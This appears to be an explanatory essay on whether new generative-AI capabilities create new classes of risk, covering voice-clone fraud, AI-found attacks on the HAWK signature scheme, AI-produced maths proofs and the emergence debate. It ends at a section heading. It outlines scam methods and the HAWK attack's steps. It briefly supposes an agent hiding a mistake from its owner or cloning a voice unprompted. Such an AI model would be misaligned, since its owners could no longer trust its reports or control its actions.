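# New capabilities in generative AI and whether they create new classes of risk

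## What does it mean to call a capability, or a risk, new?

Generative AI systems use patterns learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, code, images, sound or video, and increasingly to carry out actions on a computer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, developers have repeatedly announced that a new system can do something no earlier system could. Some of those announcements came with a warning that the new ability makes a new kind of danger possible. Existing laws and defences may need only more money and staff to handle a larger version of an old danger, but they may miss a new kind of danger altogether. People disagree about whether these dangers are new partly because they use the word "new" to mean several different things.

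### From model to agent

These systems use neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Developers don't write the rules that a network follows. In pre-training, the first stage, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Language models are mostly trained at this stage to predict the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by giving it worked examples, rewarding outputs that people prefer and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a computer can check.

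One model can do many tasks because its training data covers many subjects. To predict legal, chemical and programming texts well, a network has to learn much of what those texts share and how they differ. Users then choose the task by describing it. Such a general model gains related capabilities together, so one that can write working software can also help to write malicious software. Its generality also makes it hard to list in advance what it will be able to do, and researchers dispute whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

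A model is only one component of the product that people use. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. To make an agent, developers add software, often called scaffolding, that lets a model work towards a goal over many steps. The model generates a step, the software carries it out in a browser or terminal and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent's bad step takes effect at once, perhaps by deleting a file or paying the wrong account, so a person has less chance to intervene. The weights may be identical in both cases, so connecting a model to tools can create a risk without changing the model.

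### Capabilities are not yet risks

A capability is what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what the system tends to do without anyone asking. The two need different measurements, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out to show. They begin with a standard formula from educational testing for the probability that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on a question of difficulty b:

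P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and a sets how steeply the curve climbs. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always helps. More of a propensity does not always help, so for propensities the team multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless or timid system chooses badly even if it is good at arithmetic.

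The team pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Estimates of these tendencies from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. But the questions were easy multiple-choice items and the team had induced the tendencies themselves, so the results don't establish that the method can measure whether an agent would hide a mistake from its owner.

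Whether a model's capabilities or its tendencies matter more depends on where the harm would start. A fraudster already intends harm, so the main questions about the model are whether it can do the task and whether it will refuse. When an agent has free access to someone's accounts, the owner also needs to know what it does without being asked.

Writers on AI often use hazard, risk and threat interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while a risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies both definitions to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. By these definitions, a dangerous capability is a hazard.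 Propensities are harder to classify. The same paper raises the question of whether a system's badly specified goal is a hazard in itself, or only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers a workable approach, using capability tests to assess the hazard and propensity tests to help assess how likely the capability is to cause harm.

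A threat model describes a path from a capability to a harm, including the actor, the steps and the target. Some writers prefer the term "risk model" because "threat" implies an attacker, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that some AI risks involve no clear attacker.

The distinction between capabilities and risks matters most for any claim of novelty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues that drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". In the paper's account, harm results from the interaction of what a model can do, what attackers do and how vulnerable the target is, so a better test score does not translate directly into more damage. One method the paper reviews estimates how often someone attempts an attack,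 how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

Suppose, for illustration, that fraudsters make 10,000 calls a year with imitated voices, one call in 200 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected loss is $250,000 a year. If families start to check such calls and only one in 5,000 succeeds, the expected loss falls to $10,000, even though the imitation software is as good as before.

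The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar structure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists capabilities and propensities separately as possible sources of risk, and adds a third list for a model's affordances and surroundings: its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the vulnerability of whatever it might affect. A change in any of these can alter the risk, even if testing the model alone would not detect the change.

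### Four senses in which a capability can be new

A person who calls a capability new may mean any of these:

- no machine had it before, although people did;
- no human had it either;
- some people had it, but a particular group lacked it until now;
- it existed, but it was too slow or too costly to matter.

Voice cloning, which produces a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice, gets a different answer from one line to the next.

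Copying a particular person's voice is new for machines, or was a few years ago. Software has read text aloud for decades, but a convincing copy of one speaker used to require long recordings. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of audio yielded a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. It is unclear what that percentage measures. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used a more useful measure and found that listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

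One sense of "new" is that no human had the capability before. Voice cloning is not new in this sense, since impressionists have long been able to fool listeners. No impressionist can imitate any stranger's voice after three seconds, at any hour, for thousands of calls, but that is a difference in speed and cost, which belongs further down the list.

The case for novelty is much stronger when we ask who has the ability, because people with no gift for mimicry and no technical training can now do what only a few performers could do before. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products. Arshad reports that four of them let its researchers easily clone a voice from public recordings, with no technical check on the speaker's consent, only a box for the user to tick.

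The cost of imitating a voice has also fallen. In May, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, took a call from a man who said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and who played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter had been at work the whole time. If the caller had needed to find and pay an actor who could pass for the daughter, he would have had little of the $5,400 left. The lower cost may also explain why the scammers in Cole (2026), *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, imitated a specific sheriff, whose voice would once have been worth imitating only in an unusually lucrative fraud.

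### Five senses in which a risk can be new

A new capability in any of those senses may or may not bring a new risk. There are again several things a speaker might have in mind:

- the harm itself has not occurred before;
- an actor can now cause it who could not before;
- the harm is familiar, but the path to it is new;
- the cause is new, because the harm starts with the system and not with its user;
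- a safeguard that used to work has stopped working.

Some developers and lawmakers have turned ideas like these into formal tests. In everyday terms, the harm in voice-clone fraud is old, because people lost money to callers posing as desperate relatives well before voice-cloning software existed.

Cheap tools have clearly widened the set of people who can impersonate a given individual. It is harder to tell whether they have drawn actors into fraud who would otherwise have stayed out of it, and counts of victims and losses cannot settle that question. The callers in the Martinez case may well have been able to stage a cruder kidnapping hoax without such tools, using a sobbing accomplice and a bad phone line.

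The path is new. A fraudster takes a clip from a video posted on Instagram or TikTok, uses it to generate a plea for help in the same voice, and plays that to a parent. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

The cause is not new, since a person decides to commit the fraud and the software produces what that person asked for. The cause would be new if an agent told to raise money cloned a voice on its own initiative.

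The safeguard has weakened most. Recognising a voice used to be decent evidence of who was speaking, and people relied on it without thinking of it as a security measure. In Hong Kong in 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup received a message that he suspected was a fraud. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call where he saw and heard people he took for his colleagues. Every other participant was a fake, and he paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He was reassured by familiar faces and voices, which fraudsters could now manufacture.

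A police officer who calls voice-clone fraud an old crime and a bank security team that calls it a new threat can both be right.

### Classes depend on their purpose

A class of risk is a group of risks that people treat together because they share a cause, a path to harm or a remedy. Institutions have reason to group the same events in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by how harm comes about: through misuse, malfunction, or wide deployment across society. The report says that a risk may fall under more than one heading.

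The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) groups reports of online crime by type of scheme. An IC3 brochure ranks 2025 losses from investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, through business email compromise, romance scams and government impersonation, to credit card and check fraud, at $282 million. AI is not among the ten largest categories. For 2025, IC3 did begin recording whether a complaint referred to AI, but as what Techlicious calls a "complaint descriptor", a tag that can be attached to any type of crime. PPC Land reported that 22,364 of about a million complaints carried the tag, with losses of more than $893 million, roughly 4% of the $20.877 billion total. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the investment losses to confirmed AI-assisted fraud.

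These figures are probably too low, because victims do not always know that a voice or face was synthetic. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, found that 12% of the scams respondents reported involved AI or a deepfake. Even at that rate, most fraud that Americans report has no known connection with AI. A tag seems sensible for an agency that has to trace payments and find the people behind them, because a fake investment is the same kind of fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the sales pitch.

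For a family, the useful question is whether the old precautions still work. Some do not. Listening carefully helps little against a good voice clone, and clumsy grammar no longer gives the fraudster away. Hyun recommends a code word that only the family knows. Companies that sell cloning tools could verify that a speaker has consented, and the companies behind two of the six products that Consumer Reports examined had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

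Whether a class of risk is new is partly a question of fact, because it depends on whether old remedies still work, and the answer can be mixed. In Martinez, recognising the daughter's voice failed as a check, but ringing her exposed the fraud. Del Mastro rang her only when nobody appeared at the agreed meeting place, and a call five hours earlier would also have exposed it.

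## Which capabilities have been announced as new, and how did the announcements hold up?

Voice-cloning tools reached fraudsters with little publicity. Other capabilities were formally announced, usually by the company that built the system and often before anyone outside could test it. People have had years to check the older announcements, but the most striking ones date from the second half of 2026.

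### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it had trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs and could also translate, summarise and answer questions at a rudimentary level, without training on those tasks. OpenAI feared malicious uses, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one.

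OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), listed the misuses the company had in mind: fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) later used this as a standard example of staged release. The first version was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review, and the last had all 1.5 billion weights.

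OpenAI's warning, whether or not it doubled as publicity, was right about the model's capability but premature about its misuse. OpenAI's research partners found that the model's output could be as credible as articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI's follow-up reported only "minimal evidence" of misuse, but that finding is limited because the public had only the smaller versions for most of that period, and propagandists do not usually disclose their tools. Withholding the model also did little to delay others. Five other groups had replicated it before OpenAI released it in full, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

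When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it claimed a new way to get a model to do a task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and left the last one unfinished. The model completed it by following the pattern, with no change to its weights. Given examples, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem in the test and about 80% of the three-digit ones, but fewer than 10% of the five-digit ones.

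The performance held up, and giving examples in a prompt became an ordinary way to use a language model. The description of this as "learning" has held up less well. Brown and colleagues were unsure whether the model learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had met in training. In 2022 Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct answers in such examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. In those tasks, at least, the examples mostly showed the model what kind of answer to give.

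The boldest of these early claims came in March 2023 from a Microsoft team with early access to GPT-4. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al.) argued that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of a system with general intelligence. The paper's many demonstrations included GPT-4 explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and writing code that drew a recognisable unicorn. The team admitted that its method was informal and subjective, and it listed failures in planning and simple arithmetic. Outsiders could not repeat the tests exactly because the public never had that version of the model.

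Anyone who later used GPT-4 could see many of the individual abilities. The main claim, about general intelligence, was harder to check because researchers had no agreed test for it and still argue about the term.

### What there is to check in a discovery

The announcements of 2026 are easier to examine because each came with something others could inspect: a proof, a working attack or a pattern in DNA. In each case, a company said its system had found something nobody knew. Readers can judge these claims by whether the result is correct, whether anyone had found it before, and how much people steered the work. A result can be correct but already known, or correct and new but dependent on a hint from someone who knew where to look.

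### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a private key. HAWK was a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and in May 2026 it reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Its designers started from a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and published a disguised description of it. Anyone who can undo the disguise has the private key.

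The symmetries of a grid are the ways of moving it that leave it looking the same. Some symmetries of HAWK's disguised lattice were public and harmless. Van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK* (2025), proved that an attacker who knew one more symmetry could recover the key by searching a lattice of at most half the dimension. The number of steps in such a search grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces it to roughly its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. Van Gent and Pulles left open whether anyone could find the extra symmetry, but took their theorem as a sign that finding it was probably hard.

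Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack on HAWK, which two Anthropic researchers, Straznickas and Weis (2026), describe. The attacker uses public information to compute a second lattice whose shortest vector is the missing symmetry. A method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, finds that vector, and the procedure of van Gent and Pulles turns it into the key. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected number of operations from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

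Anyone can run the code on a fresh key and see whether it works, so there is little doubt that the result is correct. Anthropic published a second result on the same day that nobody can test this way. It was a faster attack on a version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, with seven of the usual ten rounds. An attacker would need the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is too many to be practical. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model took a week to devise the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

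Anthropic gives a fairly full account of how people steered the work. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at the company's usual prices. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. The central idea came from an exchange between two agents, one of which had dropped it as infeasible before the other made it work. In the AES project, the first runs ended with messages that the cipher was too hard. The researcher told the model to keep the target and look for something worth publishing, then sent only three substantive prompts over the next three days, none of which contained any cryptography. The human contribution was to choose a goal and insist on it, which mattered but could have been done by someone with no training in the field.

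Cryptographers disagree about how much was left to find. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. Ducas points to three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and says that finding the direction is harder than taking the last step. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports both views and adds that a person reached similar results later the same week. Cong Ling, who had proposed two attacks with colleagues, by contrast called the discovery "a historic moment in cryptology" and said that AI had outpaced his group twice. Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces his message. The other time was in July, when Saarinen used AI models to test the group's claim of a much faster attack on HAWK and found that one of its assumptions failed.

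These views are compatible. The step was small for people who already knew the field, and a model took it before any of them did.

HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so the withdrawal was less sudden than it looks. They could have restored the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's appeal was that it was small and fast.

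### Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that does not compress, and with its density set to 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. A disproof could use an outside force, provided that the force was smooth as well.

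On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released such a disproof. The difficulty was keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that speeds up without limit and solve the equation for the force that would drive it, but that force normally becomes infinite or jagged too. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all grow without bound, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

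The result is proved. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

The dispute began over who had the idea. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, had spent about a year on the same approach, using several companies' models. By 15 August they had a blow-up result with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They made that result public hours before OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method.

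In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI confirms part of this. Its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, which prompted them to try an internal model on all the Clay problems still open. The company denies the rest, saying that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that nobody looked up their user data. It also says that the pair have priority for the forced Euler result. It considers it unlikely, but says it cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. According to Live Science, OpenAI also says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the August breakthrough did not reach the model through training, but that assurance does not cover the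 months of slower work before it.

Both teams also relied heavily on work by two mathematicians who had not used AI. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singular flows for Euler by stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers, but the combined force was not smooth, and making it smooth was the remaining step. OpenAI's agents reached their own Euler result, which needs no outside force, by quite different means, but Scientific American notes that their Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Priority is still disputed because of that similarity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute also raises the practical question of whether other scientists can safely use a company's tools on unpublished work.

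Buckmaster also objects to OpenAI's initial description of the human part in the work as very small. In OpenAI's published account, staff managed the agents a good deal. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that would lead to a proof, and other groups the versions that would lead to a disproof. After about 100 agents solved the Euler problem in some 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other Clay problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. They also used a coding tool to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of the "Sparks" paper, put the cost at several million dollars. The account doesn't describe anyone supplying the mathematics, but people did decide which problem looked ready to be solved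 and which partial results were worth sharing.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge also proved, with heavy use of AI, that a Navier–Stokes flow can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the result that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Most experts write the problem without the force, according to Scientific American.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables both are sums of very many terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that computes it quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut. Over ordinary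 numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions in Lean. Because two companies released proofs on the same day, such results are hard to attribute to a single developer's luck or methods.

### The enzyme system

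Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown set of enzymes "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeating sequence in the DNA of bacteria. The new system has similar repeats and is found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, and one spotted the repeats "by eye", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*.

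The pattern exists in data that other biologists can examine. What the enzymes do was still unknown in early October, so the comparison with CRISPR describes how the DNA looks and is not evidence of how it could be used. This kind of work also still needs people, as human scientists perform all the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory, according to a company statement reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

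Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the discovery matched his group's unpublished research. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reported that he had studied the system for four years and that his team had often used Claude. He suspected that the discovery had drawn on important findings they had given it. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported milder comments that he later made to CNN. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

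In response to the first suspicion, Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. The Irish Times republished the story as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic's response to the second suspicion is its original statement about high-level direction. A full record of the prompts would do much to settle the matter. Anthropic published its researcher's messages for the AES attack, typing errors included, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts.

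In his complaint, Mestre does not dispute the finding. If his group found the same enzymes independently, that is good evidence that the system is real. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its agents took less than a day to find something that no one had published, although a few people in Copenhagen already knew about it.

### Why discovery matters for risk

A system that can only repeat published knowledge may save a criminal weeks of reading, but any method it supplies is one that a patient reader could have found. Defenders can prepare by studying the same literature, and they could also try to keep the most dangerous documents out of the training data. A system that makes discoveries is not limited to published methods, so defenders can no longer use their list of known weaknesses to determine what an attacker might know.

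The attack on HAWK is the best evidence here that this has begun to happen, because the model discovered the method of attack. The scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and the person who ran the model was not an expert in the field. Anthropic reports that the same model also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack needed far more computation than any computer could do. Models have also found many flaws in working software, which are a more immediate danger than flaws in a candidate standard.

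Filtering documents would also have helped little in this case. Saarinen describes most of the ingredients of the attack as well known to the HAWK team. One of them was the theorem of van Gent and Pulles, who wrote in their abstract, correctly at the time, that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Someone filtering out dangerous papers would have had no reason to remove theirs, but a year later the theorem was part of a working attack.

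The damage was limited because nobody had deployed HAWK. Its larger keys are still impractical to break, and the attack does not carry over to the other candidates in the competition. People broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, more severely, in an hour on a laptop. The model extended research that specialists had already brought close to success, so this attack is poor evidence that a model could open up a dangerous field in which nobody had laid the groundwork.

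HAWK also belongs to a field where a computer can check whether an idea works. The agents could test each guess in software, discard the failures with little effort and finish with a program that recovered real keys. Lean similarly checks proofs by computer. Someone looking for a more dangerous virus would have to grow and test each candidate in a laboratory, where an experiment can take weeks and fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. A model's success at breaking HAWK is therefore little evidence of how well it would do at finding such a virus.

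## Do new capabilities appear suddenly, or do the tests make them look sudden?

The full-sized GPT-3 could usually add three-digit numbers, but the smallest versions almost never could. If a dangerous ability appeared in the same way, a developer could test a model, find nothing alarming, and then train a larger one that could do something nobody had prepared for. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such jumps happen inside the models or come from how people score them.

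### The case for sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that extending the trend from smaller models would not be enough to predict such an ability.

Their graphs plot a model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. The line stays flat at the level of random guessing and then rises sharply. The team collected eight examples from five families of models. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects such as history and law. On the arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did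 no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did substantially better.

Test scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts. GPT-3 could not reliably beat guessing at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, which kept the same general design but had 540 billion weights.

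Wei and colleagues also labelled 67 of the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, as emergent. They found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent. The share was fairly low among arithmetic and mathematics tasks. Every model they looked at performed at chance on dozens of tasks, including sudoku and finding checkmate in one move.

The team's own results show that an ability does not always appear at the same model size. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed with more than twice as many weights, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The team also looked at the loss, a measure that rises when a model gives little probability to the right answer. On all six BIG-Bench tasks they checked, the loss kept falling among small models while their scores stayed at chance, so the scores did not reflect the improvement.

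### How a score can create a jump

That gap between loss and score is the starting point for Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long, a token being a word or fragment of a word, and that an answer earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

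chance of a correct answer = p¹⁰

and for an answer of L tokens it is p to the power L. A few values show what this does to steady progress:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy improves from 0.50 to 0.80, it makes three fewer errors in every ten tokens, but its score rises by only 11 points. Improving from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors and adds 49 points. Someone who saw only the scores in the right-hand column would think the ability appeared at around 0.90. A small test makes the effect worse. On a 100-question test, a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each question will most likely score zero and look incapable.

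Schaeffer and colleagues begin one step further back, with the finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N weights, they write

loss = (N/c)^α, where α is negative

p = e^(−loss)

accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

These formulas contain no sudden jumps. A larger model has a smaller loss, and the exponent L makes the final score very sensitive to that loss. The team acknowledges that errors are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

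To test the idea, they had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly. They knew of no earlier report of such jumps in vision models.

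Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence, and two accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand. One was exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model rates the correct option as the most probable and no credit otherwise. This count would be weaker evidence that the metrics produce the jumps if BIG-Bench also used those two far more often than the rest. LaMDA provides more direct evidence, because its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth.

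The paper claims less than its title suggests. It concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and it allows that language models may still have such abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported a broader claim from Schaeffer, that people could perhaps set aside the worry about unpredictable capabilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully ruled out emergence.

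### When all or nothing is the right measure

Partial credit helps with forecasting, but it can be the wrong measure of danger. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the outcome that matters for policy is often all-or-nothing. A secret key with two wrong digits, for example, opens nothing. If an attack needs ten steps and each succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance of success is p¹⁰. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.95 on each step raises that chance from about one in nine to about three in five, so the jump in the score corresponds to a jump in the harm somebody can do.

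Real attacks differ from the formula, sometimes in the attacker's favour. An agent can often see that a step has failed and try again. If it gets one more try at each step with the same odds, a step that worked 80% of the time now works 96% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. The agent gets no second try at a step that alerts the defender when it fails. Errors also tend to cluster, since a model that has misunderstood its target may go wrong at every step. The right score also depends on the threat model. Partial credit is more accurate when the attacker has some skill, since he may need only nine-tenths of a malicious program and can write the rest himself.

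### Jumps that survive a smoother score

If the measure were the whole explanation, every jump would vanish under a continuous one. Some have not.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion weights, from scratch on the same English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pre-training loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) instead of model size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or larger ones trained on less.

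On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and math word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve before the threshold, but they explain that this proves little because a model can improve its score by spreading its confidence more evenly, without learning anything about the answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while a model that spreads its confidence evenly scores (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)²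 = 0.75. In their experiment, the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The same effect may partly explain the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA.

The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the developers split that text into tokens. Du and colleagues say that larger models may not show any further thresholds.

It is also unclear what a model learns when it crosses the threshold on MMLU, because scoring requires both some knowledge of the subject and replies in the exam's format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jumps on MMLU to the format. They took a small open model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the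 mixture, most copies scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not give valid answers. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around that level or better. Much of this abrupt improvement came from learning to answer in the exam's format.

### The part played by luck

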